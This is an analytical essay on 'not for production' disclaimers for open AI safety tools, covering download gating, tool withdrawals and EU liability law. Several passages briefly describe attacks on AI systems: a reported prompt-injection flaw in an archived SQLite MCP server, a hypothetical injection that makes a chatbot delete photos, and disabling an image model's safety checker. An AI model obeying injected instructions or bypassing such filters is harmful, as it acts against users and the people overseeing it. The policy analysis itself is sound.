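Expiry is riskier for a safety filter than for a web feature. A website whose experimental animation stops working can usually show a still picture. If a chatbot's filter stops working, the company has to take the chatbot offline or let it answer without checks, and a badly written program might let it answer unchecked automatically. The filter's maker would need to give plenty of notice and make the expired library fail at startup rather than in the middle of a conversation.

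A usage cap would require much more detailed reporting than NVIDIA's telemetry, and it wouldn't work if users could switch the reports off. A maker could avoid all these problems by keeping the weights on its own servers and checking the messages developers send. It could then register users, set expiry dates and enforce a cap as strictly as Chrome does. But the maker would receive other people's private conversations, and researchers could no longer download the model to study how it works.

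### Gated downloads and ungated copies

Gating is the strongest control Hugging Face gives publishers who still want people to download a model. Even after a developer gets access, code that fetches the model needs a token from the developer's account. An automatic download on a new server fails without that token, so someone at the company has to request access at least once.

That interruption can change what developers choose. One developer in Banyongrakkul and colleagues' study switched models to avoid such a download. But a single case can't show how often this happens, and no published study seems to compare downloads or deployments before and after a publisher gated a safety tool.

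The gate also covers only the original page. An approved user can upload the files again without a gate, and a developer searching for the model may find that copy first. Ungated copies of Meta's gated Llama models have long been available on Hugging Face. Some licences, including Apache and MIT, permit this kind of re-uploading.

Other users are unlikely to police such copies. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, collected data on 1.12 million Hugging Face models from 2022 to 2024. Only 8.5% had received any comment or suggested change. They argue that rules about a model's use have little support without a lasting community around the model. If only automated systems visit the page of a copied toxicity classifier to download it, nobody will notice that the gate or the model card is missing.

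### Withdrawing a tool after release

In 2025, Microsoft tried to withdraw VibeVoice, a research model that generates long audio conversations between several synthetic voices. It had released the model that August under the MIT licence. Microsoft described VibeVoice as intended for research and development, and advised against commercial or real-world use without further testing. VibeVoice isn't a safety tool, but many safety tools have the same kind of disclaimer.

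In early September, Microsoft disabled the project's GitHub repository. It said it had found people using the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated intent, but didn't say how. By then, many people had the code and weights. Volunteers put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, where anyone could still download them, and Microsoft had no obvious way to object under the MIT licence.

The withdrawal probably reduced casual use, since links in old tutorials stopped working and some people wouldn't have looked for a copy, but nobody seems to have measured this. New users also had to get the model from strangers, who could leave out Microsoft's advice or change the code. If the licence had matched the disclaimer, Microsoft would at least have had grounds to ask hosts to remove the copies.

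Anthropic took a milder step when it archived a database server on 29 May 2025, which left the code available but ended maintenance. The server let a language model read and change databases in SQLite, a widely used format. It was one of a set of small reference programs that Anthropic had published to show developers how to use its Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to other software.

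In June the security company Trend Micro reported that the server had a serious flaw. An attacker could hide database commands in ordinary-looking text, and those commands could later plant instructions for an AI agent to follow. The project was archived, and Anthropic didn't plan to fix it. According to Trend Micro, people had already forked or copied the code more than 5,000 times.

The 5,000 figure doesn't show how many products had the flaw. A fork is a copy that a GitHub user keeps in their own account, often just to read or experiment with, and GitHub counts forks for the whole repository, which also contained many other reference servers. Archiving showed new visitors that the project had ended but didn't change existing copies, so anyone who had built on the SQLite server had to find out about the flaw and fix it themselves.

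### The case against stronger controls

Tighter controls deter researchers as well as companies. When browser makers stopped using prefixes, many hid new features behind settings that users had to switch on. In *I don’t know the answer (prefixes v experimental)*, Frain worried that hardly anyone except authors and specialists would take the time to try them. Serious shortcomings might then go unnoticed until the features were finished.

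Safety tools also need outside testers. Independent researchers discovered that the Stable Diffusion safety checker did not screen for violence, which they could do because they were able to download it and take it apart. Requiring them to request access would hardly have slowed them down if approval were automatic. If the checker's makers had reviewed each request, they could have rejected the people most likely to embarrass them, and students or researchers without a well-known employer might have had trouble getting access.

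Ungated copies make this trade-off worse because the gate then mostly burdens the people who respect it. A university group may wait two weeks for approval while a careless company downloads a copy in a minute. Gating is therefore more useful for showing well-meaning developers the conditions than for stopping determined ones. Automatic approval after a short, clear notice is probably enough to inform well-meaning developers.

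Stronger controls also give private platforms more say over what people may build. Even Giuca, who wanted fewer restrictions on Chrome's experiments, thought offering them only to chosen partners would be "dangerous territory" for control over the web. Hugging Face has a similar position among AI developers. If it decided which filters were ready for products, it would be judging software made by its customers and competitors.

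Hugging Face faced an early test of that power in 2022, when Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a notoriously hateful internet forum. According to *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024), within three days the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment inappropriate but said the model could stay if Kilcher added more disclaimers and disabled the features that let visitors try it or deploy it with one click. The staff later decided to block access completely.

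Hugging Face's decision to block the model was easy to defend, given what the model produced. But one user objected that "a model is a tool", and researchers could have used this one to study or detect hate speech. The company's process is more worrying than its decision. Gorwa and Veale note that it had no content policy for such a case, so it first offered Kilcher one set of conditions and then gave him a different answer, and neither could be checked against a published rule.

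## Does the law give a disclaimer any force?

Under EU law, a "not for production" notice gives almost no protection to a company that ignores it. The notice may help the tool's maker, though a maker who gives the tool away non-commercially usually has no legal obligations even without one. A few kinds of notice have a defined legal effect, but they need specific wording that ordinary disclaimers lack.

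### One failed filter

Suppose a company sells a chatbot in the EU as a phone app. The company screens the chatbot's answers with an open guardrail library whose README is marked "not for production", much as NVIDIA's was for NeMo Guardrails. The library's Apache licence permits this use. One day the filter passes an answer that recommends a toxic dose of a painkiller, and a user who follows the advice is hospitalised. Another time, an attacker gets hidden instructions past the filter and makes the chatbot delete a customer's family photos.

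The library might come from a university group that gives it away, or from a technology company that also sells a supported version. In most of what follows, that difference matters more than the disclaimer.

The main EU laws that bear on the case are all new, and some of their rules don't apply yet.

| Law | What it covers in the example | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | the app's security against the attacker | reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
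| Product Liability Directive | compensation for the poisoned user and the lost photos | covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026 |
| AI Act | the chatbot as an AI system, and any general-purpose model behind it | most rules since 2 August 2026; high-risk rules from December 2027 and August 2028 |

The AI Act dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The liability rules also depend on national governments, which must write the directive into national law. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for doing so. If a country misses it, an injured person there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

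### What the company owes on security

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers software supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even if the software is free. That includes the phone app and the company's own server functions that the app needs. The Act probably would not cover a chatbot that exists only as a website.

Under Article 13, the company must exercise "due diligence" when it builds other people's components into its product, so that they don't compromise the product's security. The duty explicitly includes open-source components that nobody has supplied commercially. The Act's introduction suggests ways to do this, such as checking a component's history of security updates, searching public databases for known flaws, or running extra security tests. It doesn't list reading the README, but a company that overlooked a warning at the top of the library's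 main page would struggle to show that it had been careful.

This duty concerns only cybersecurity. It covers the case of the attacker who deleted the photos, but probably not the toxic dose, because there the filter made a mistake without anyone attacking the system. Most of the errors researchers have measured in safety tools, such as blocking harmless messages or flagging a dialect as offensive, also happen without an attack.

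The company also has to handle security flaws for as long as people are likely to use the product, normally at least five years. This could be a burden if the component is an abandoned prototype. A company that launched an app containing Rebuff in January 2028 would normally have to handle the app's security flaws until at least January 2033, more than eight years after the last recorded change to Rebuff's code. If the company found a flaw in Rebuff, it would have to report it to the maintainers and share any fix it wrote.

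The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced that one part of the Act, the reporting duties, took effect on 11 September. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), a company has 24 hours to send an early warning after learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and 72 hours to send a full notification. The company must report such a flaw even if it comes from the open library, regardless of any recommendation in the library's README.

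### When a "testing only" sign counts

The European Union's lawmakers treat an open-source component as commercially supplied only if its original maker monetises it, so the university group has no duties as a manufacturer under the Act if it doesn't monetise the library. Charging more than cost for technical support can count as monetisation, and so can using free software as a platform for selling other services. NVIDIA's position is less clear because it sells support for a packaged version of its free library, and the Act doesn't settle whether that makes the free version commercial.

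A company or foundation that supports an open project over the long term without monetising it may instead be an "open-source software steward", which has lighter duties. Registries are mostly exempt, because hosting a package doesn't by itself count as supplying it commercially.

One type of notice has legal effect for commercial makers. Under Article 4, EU countries can't block unfinished software that doesn't meet the Act's requirements if the maker supplies it only for testing and for a limited period. The software must carry a visible notice that it doesn't comply with the Act and won't be available for any other purpose. The maker should also assess the risks before release and meet the security requirements as far as possible.

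"Not for production" wouldn't satisfy these conditions, because it mentions neither the Act nor a period of testing. NVIDIA's warning wouldn't have either, because it stayed up for about two years, which is hard to describe as a limited test. NVIDIA did nothing wrong under the Act, since these rules didn't yet apply. But from December 2027, a commercial maker who wants to use the exception will need a different kind of notice and an end date.

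Even an accurate research-only disclaimer doesn't transfer any duty to a tool's users or release them from their own duties. A company that deploys a library with such a disclaimer would still have to exercise due diligence, and the disclaimer would be strong evidence that the company should have tested the library or chosen another one.

### Who compensates the user

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products even if they weren't careless. The poisoned user would have to prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Software counts as a product however it reaches the user, according to a passage of the Directive reproduced by Lexaris. A chatbot on a website is therefore covered, although the Cyber Resilience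 Act probably wouldn't apply to it.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's labelling, its reasonably foreseeable use and, for a product whose "very purpose is to prevent damage", any failure to prevent it. The last factor fits a safety filter well, though the user would be suing over the chatbot as a whole.

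The README notice wouldn't help the company against this claim. The user never saw it, so it couldn't have lowered the safety they were entitled to expect. The company is also liable for defective components it chose to integrate, and the library maker's partial responsibility doesn't reduce that liability. A clause excluding liability in the app's terms would fail too, because Article 15 rules out contractual limits on an injured person's rights.

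The notice could even make the company's position worse. Once the user has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, which might include its engineers' messages about the warning. The company has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but that would be hard to argue if the library's maker had warned about the fault.

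The Directive covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. It covers the deleted family photos but wouldn't cover a customer's business records. It also wouldn't cover the harm to a person whose posts a biased filter keeps removing, unless it led to a recognised psychological injury. That person might have a claim under discrimination or data-protection law, which the Directive leaves in place.

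### Whether the maker is liable too

The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so the university group would owe the user nothing under it, with or without the notice. However, IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, notes that supplying software at no charge can still count as commercial activity if users provide personal data in exchange.

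If the technology company's library counts as a commercial product, the user could sue that company as well as the seller of the chatbot. The research-only notice might help the company, since labelling and instructions affect how much safety people can expect from a component. But the court would also consider foreseeable use, and a company that tells everyone not to deploy its library, then names customers who have deployed it, could hardly argue that deployment was unforeseeable. The company would have a better defence if the fault lay in the chatbot's design, for instance if the seller had used the library to filter the user's questions but not the chatbot's answers.

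It is also unclear which parts of an open safety tool count as products. The Directive treats software as a product but excludes "mere source code", which it considers information. A package that a developer installs and runs looks more like software, while a file of model weights doesn't clearly belong to either category.

After paying the user, the chatbot seller could try to recover money from the library's maker under national law. A disclaimer can have more effect in this dispute, because Article 15 protects only the injured person. The Directive allows a small software maker and a manufacturer to agree that the manufacturer won't seek repayment. The agreement must be contractual, and it isn't clear whether a standard open-source licence that nobody negotiated would qualify. A small company selling a filter would be safer with an explicit waiver in the sales contract than with a warning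 in the README.

### Research exemptions in the AI Act

The AI Act has exemptions for research and for open-source software, and a maker might expect a research-only disclaimer to help it qualify for both. The current wording is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The Act doesn't apply to systems or models developed and supplied only for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing done before a system reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions.

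The university group could rely on this exemption for its own experiments, but the chatbot seller couldn't. Selling an app to the public isn't scientific research, even if the maker of one component intended it only for research. Calling the first few months a "research preview" wouldn't change that if real customers were using the chatbot.

The open-source exemption covers AI systems released under free and open-source licences, except for high-risk systems and those subject to the Act's bans or transparency rules. This exemption doesn't help the chatbot seller either if its own product is proprietary. But most of the Act's demanding rules concern high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, and an ordinary text chatbot isn't one. The company must make clear to users that they are talking to an AI system, but the Act contains little about the quality of the filter.

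A research-only licence can give a maker more duties. General-purpose models have their own open-source exemption, which frees their makers from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) exclude licences limited to research or non-commercial use from this exemption. A maker who releases a model under Apache could therefore keep the exemption with "research only" in the README, but would lose it by putting those words in the licence.

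The Commission allows some restrictions in an open licence, but they must be about safety, proportionate to the risk and based on objective criteria. A ban on using a model in dangerous settings might therefore be acceptable, but a blanket research-only rule also excludes harmless uses.

This rule affects few safety tools directly, because most of them aren't general-purpose models. Many guard models are retrained versions of general-purpose models. But under the guidelines, a person who modifies a model normally becomes responsible for the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training a model to classify messages usually takes far less. The rule matters more for the makers of the general-purpose models that filters are built on.

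Under the guidelines, a notice can also change who is responsible for a model. Suppose an American laboratory supplies a general-purpose model to a company outside the EU, and that company builds it into a product for the EU market. The laboratory normally counts as the model's provider and has a provider's duties. But if the laboratory has "clearly and unequivocally" excluded distribution and use in the EU, the company becomes the provider instead. A statement that the model is for research may not have this effect, since researchers work in the EU too.

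Article 25 of the Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. If a company turns someone else's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, it becomes the provider, but the original maker has to supply information and reasonable technical help unless it clearly specified that nobody should make that change. "Not for production" is probably too vague, and makers would do better to use the Act's own terms. Suppliers of components for high-risk systems normally need a written agreement with the provider, but Article 25 exempts those who publish tools under a free and open-source licence. A research-only licence would put that exemption in doubt as well.

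### Filters that the law now expects

In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose, and systems where such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them. This makes the quality of some filters a legal question. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and includes open-source systems, because the AI Act's open-source exemption doesn't extend to prohibited practices.

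The lawmakers list prompt guardrails and content classification among the possible measures. Adequate measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce the risk. A company that relied on the Stable Diffusion safety checker would have trouble meeting this standard. The checker's model card gives no test results, so the company would have to produce the evidence itself. The checker also dates from 2022, so it is probably no longer state of the art.

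The legal test is how well a company's safety measures work, so a research-only disclaimer wouldn't determine whether the company had complied. A company could lawfully use an experimental filter if its own tests showed that the system was safe enough, while a filter advertised as "production-ready" could still be inadequate.

Providers also have to consider whether users can easily get around the measures. The lawmakers mention circumvention "without significant technical modification", which sounds a lot like switching off the safety checker in Diffusers with a line of code. For an openly released image generator, a removable filter probably isn't enough, and the maker might have to clean the training data or train the model to refuse. But what counts as a reasonable correction after misuse depends on how the maker released the system, so regulators may expect less of a maker who can't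 recall copies.

A provider's description of its system has more influence on whether the system is a "safety component". A safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine, can fall under the high-risk rules. Under the amended definition, a system has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The provider determines that purpose, but its advertising counts as well as its instructions. A system can also be a safety component if its failure would endanger people, whatever its provider intended.

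### Research-only labels in medical laboratories

American rules on laboratory tests use a similar approach. A diagnostic product still in the laboratory research phase must prominently carry the label "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." Its seller doesn't have to go through the review that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires for many tests used on patients.

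A research-only label doesn't protect a seller who behaves as though the product were for patients. In 2013 guidance, the FDA said it judges a product's intended use from all the circumstances of its sale. Advertising a chemical for diagnosing a disease counts against the seller, as does helping a laboratory validate a clinical test that uses it. In 2010, for example, the FDA wrote to the DNA-analysis equipment maker Illumina about research-only chips it was supplying to companies that sold genetic tests to consumers.

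Clinical laboratories still use research-only products, often as ingredients in tests they develop themselves. There seems to be no reliable public data on how many do so, or on whether the number fell after the FDA's guidance or its letters. The FDA proposed in a 2011 draft that manufacturers stop selling these products to laboratories they knew were using them on patients, but it dropped this from the final version. Sellers therefore have reason to advertise carefully, but less reason to find out how their customers use the products.

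If a regulator judged AI safety tools the same way, it would give NVIDIA's launch announcement and customer quotes at least as much weight as the warning in the README. That could push commercial makers to give consistent advice, either by no longer promoting an experimental tool to businesses or by doing the work needed to remove the warning.

The comparison works badly for most other makers of open safety tools. A university group that uploads a classifier has no sales staff or customer list, and often doesn't know who has downloaded it, so a regulator would have little conduct to examine. Laboratories have to keep buying chemicals, so a supplier can refuse a later order, but a company needs to download a classifier only once. Clinical laboratories also have their own regulators, whereas nobody inspects a company before it adds a filter to a chatbot.

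### Disclaimers in a bill of materials

A company usually has more legal duties than the maker of an open component, so it needs to know about the disclaimers on everything in its product. One proposal is to put them in the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components that the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to draw up. A buyer or auditor could then search the list for components that are not ready for deployment, without reading every model card.

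The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can already hold much of this information. The table shows where each type of disclaimer would go in SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.5 and 1.6.

| Disclaimer | SPDX | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
| Use restriction | licence field | licence field |
| Maturity warning | support level, with "development" as one option | no dedicated field, but users can add their own |
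| Scope statement | free text about the model's application and limitations | free text about intended users, use cases and technical limitations |

A program can act on the support level in SPDX because the field has a fixed set of values. A company could set its build system to reject every component marked "development" until an engineer approves it. Free text is harder for a program to use. If Detoxify's makers wrote in its entry that they want it to help human moderators, a program could show that sentence to a reviewer, but it couldn't tell whether the company's product has any moderators. A standard field such as "human review required" would be easier to check, though makers would first have to agree on what it means.

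Someone also has to fill in the fields. Tools that generate bills of materials mostly collect data from package files, which don't include README warnings. The tools also couldn't reliably extract a scope statement from a model card, because it is written as free text. The model itself may be missing from the bill of materials, since many applications name their models only in the source code.

The legal minimum has a similar gap, since the Cyber Resilience Act only requires the list to cover a product's top-level dependencies. A chatbot company that used Vigil would have to list Vigil, but not necessarily the deepset model that Vigil calls. The Commission can specify the list's format and contents, so it could close this gap or add a field for disclaimers.

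Nobody seems to have measured whether buyers or auditors check these fields for warnings. Regulators will be able to request the lists, including to study how much the EU depends on particular components, but the Act doesn't require them to look for experimental ones. Experience with licences isn't encouraging. Hugging Face has a machine-readable licence field, but Jewitt and colleagues still found many non-commercial models in applications with permissive licences.

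Security flaws get more attention than disclaimers, probably because scanners look them up automatically and alert the company. Scanners could check for disclaimers too. If a scanner stopped a build because a filter was marked as experimental, and let the build continue only after an employee had recorded which tests the filter had passed, the company would have to decide what to do about the warning. It would also have a record to show a court or regulator if the filter later failed.
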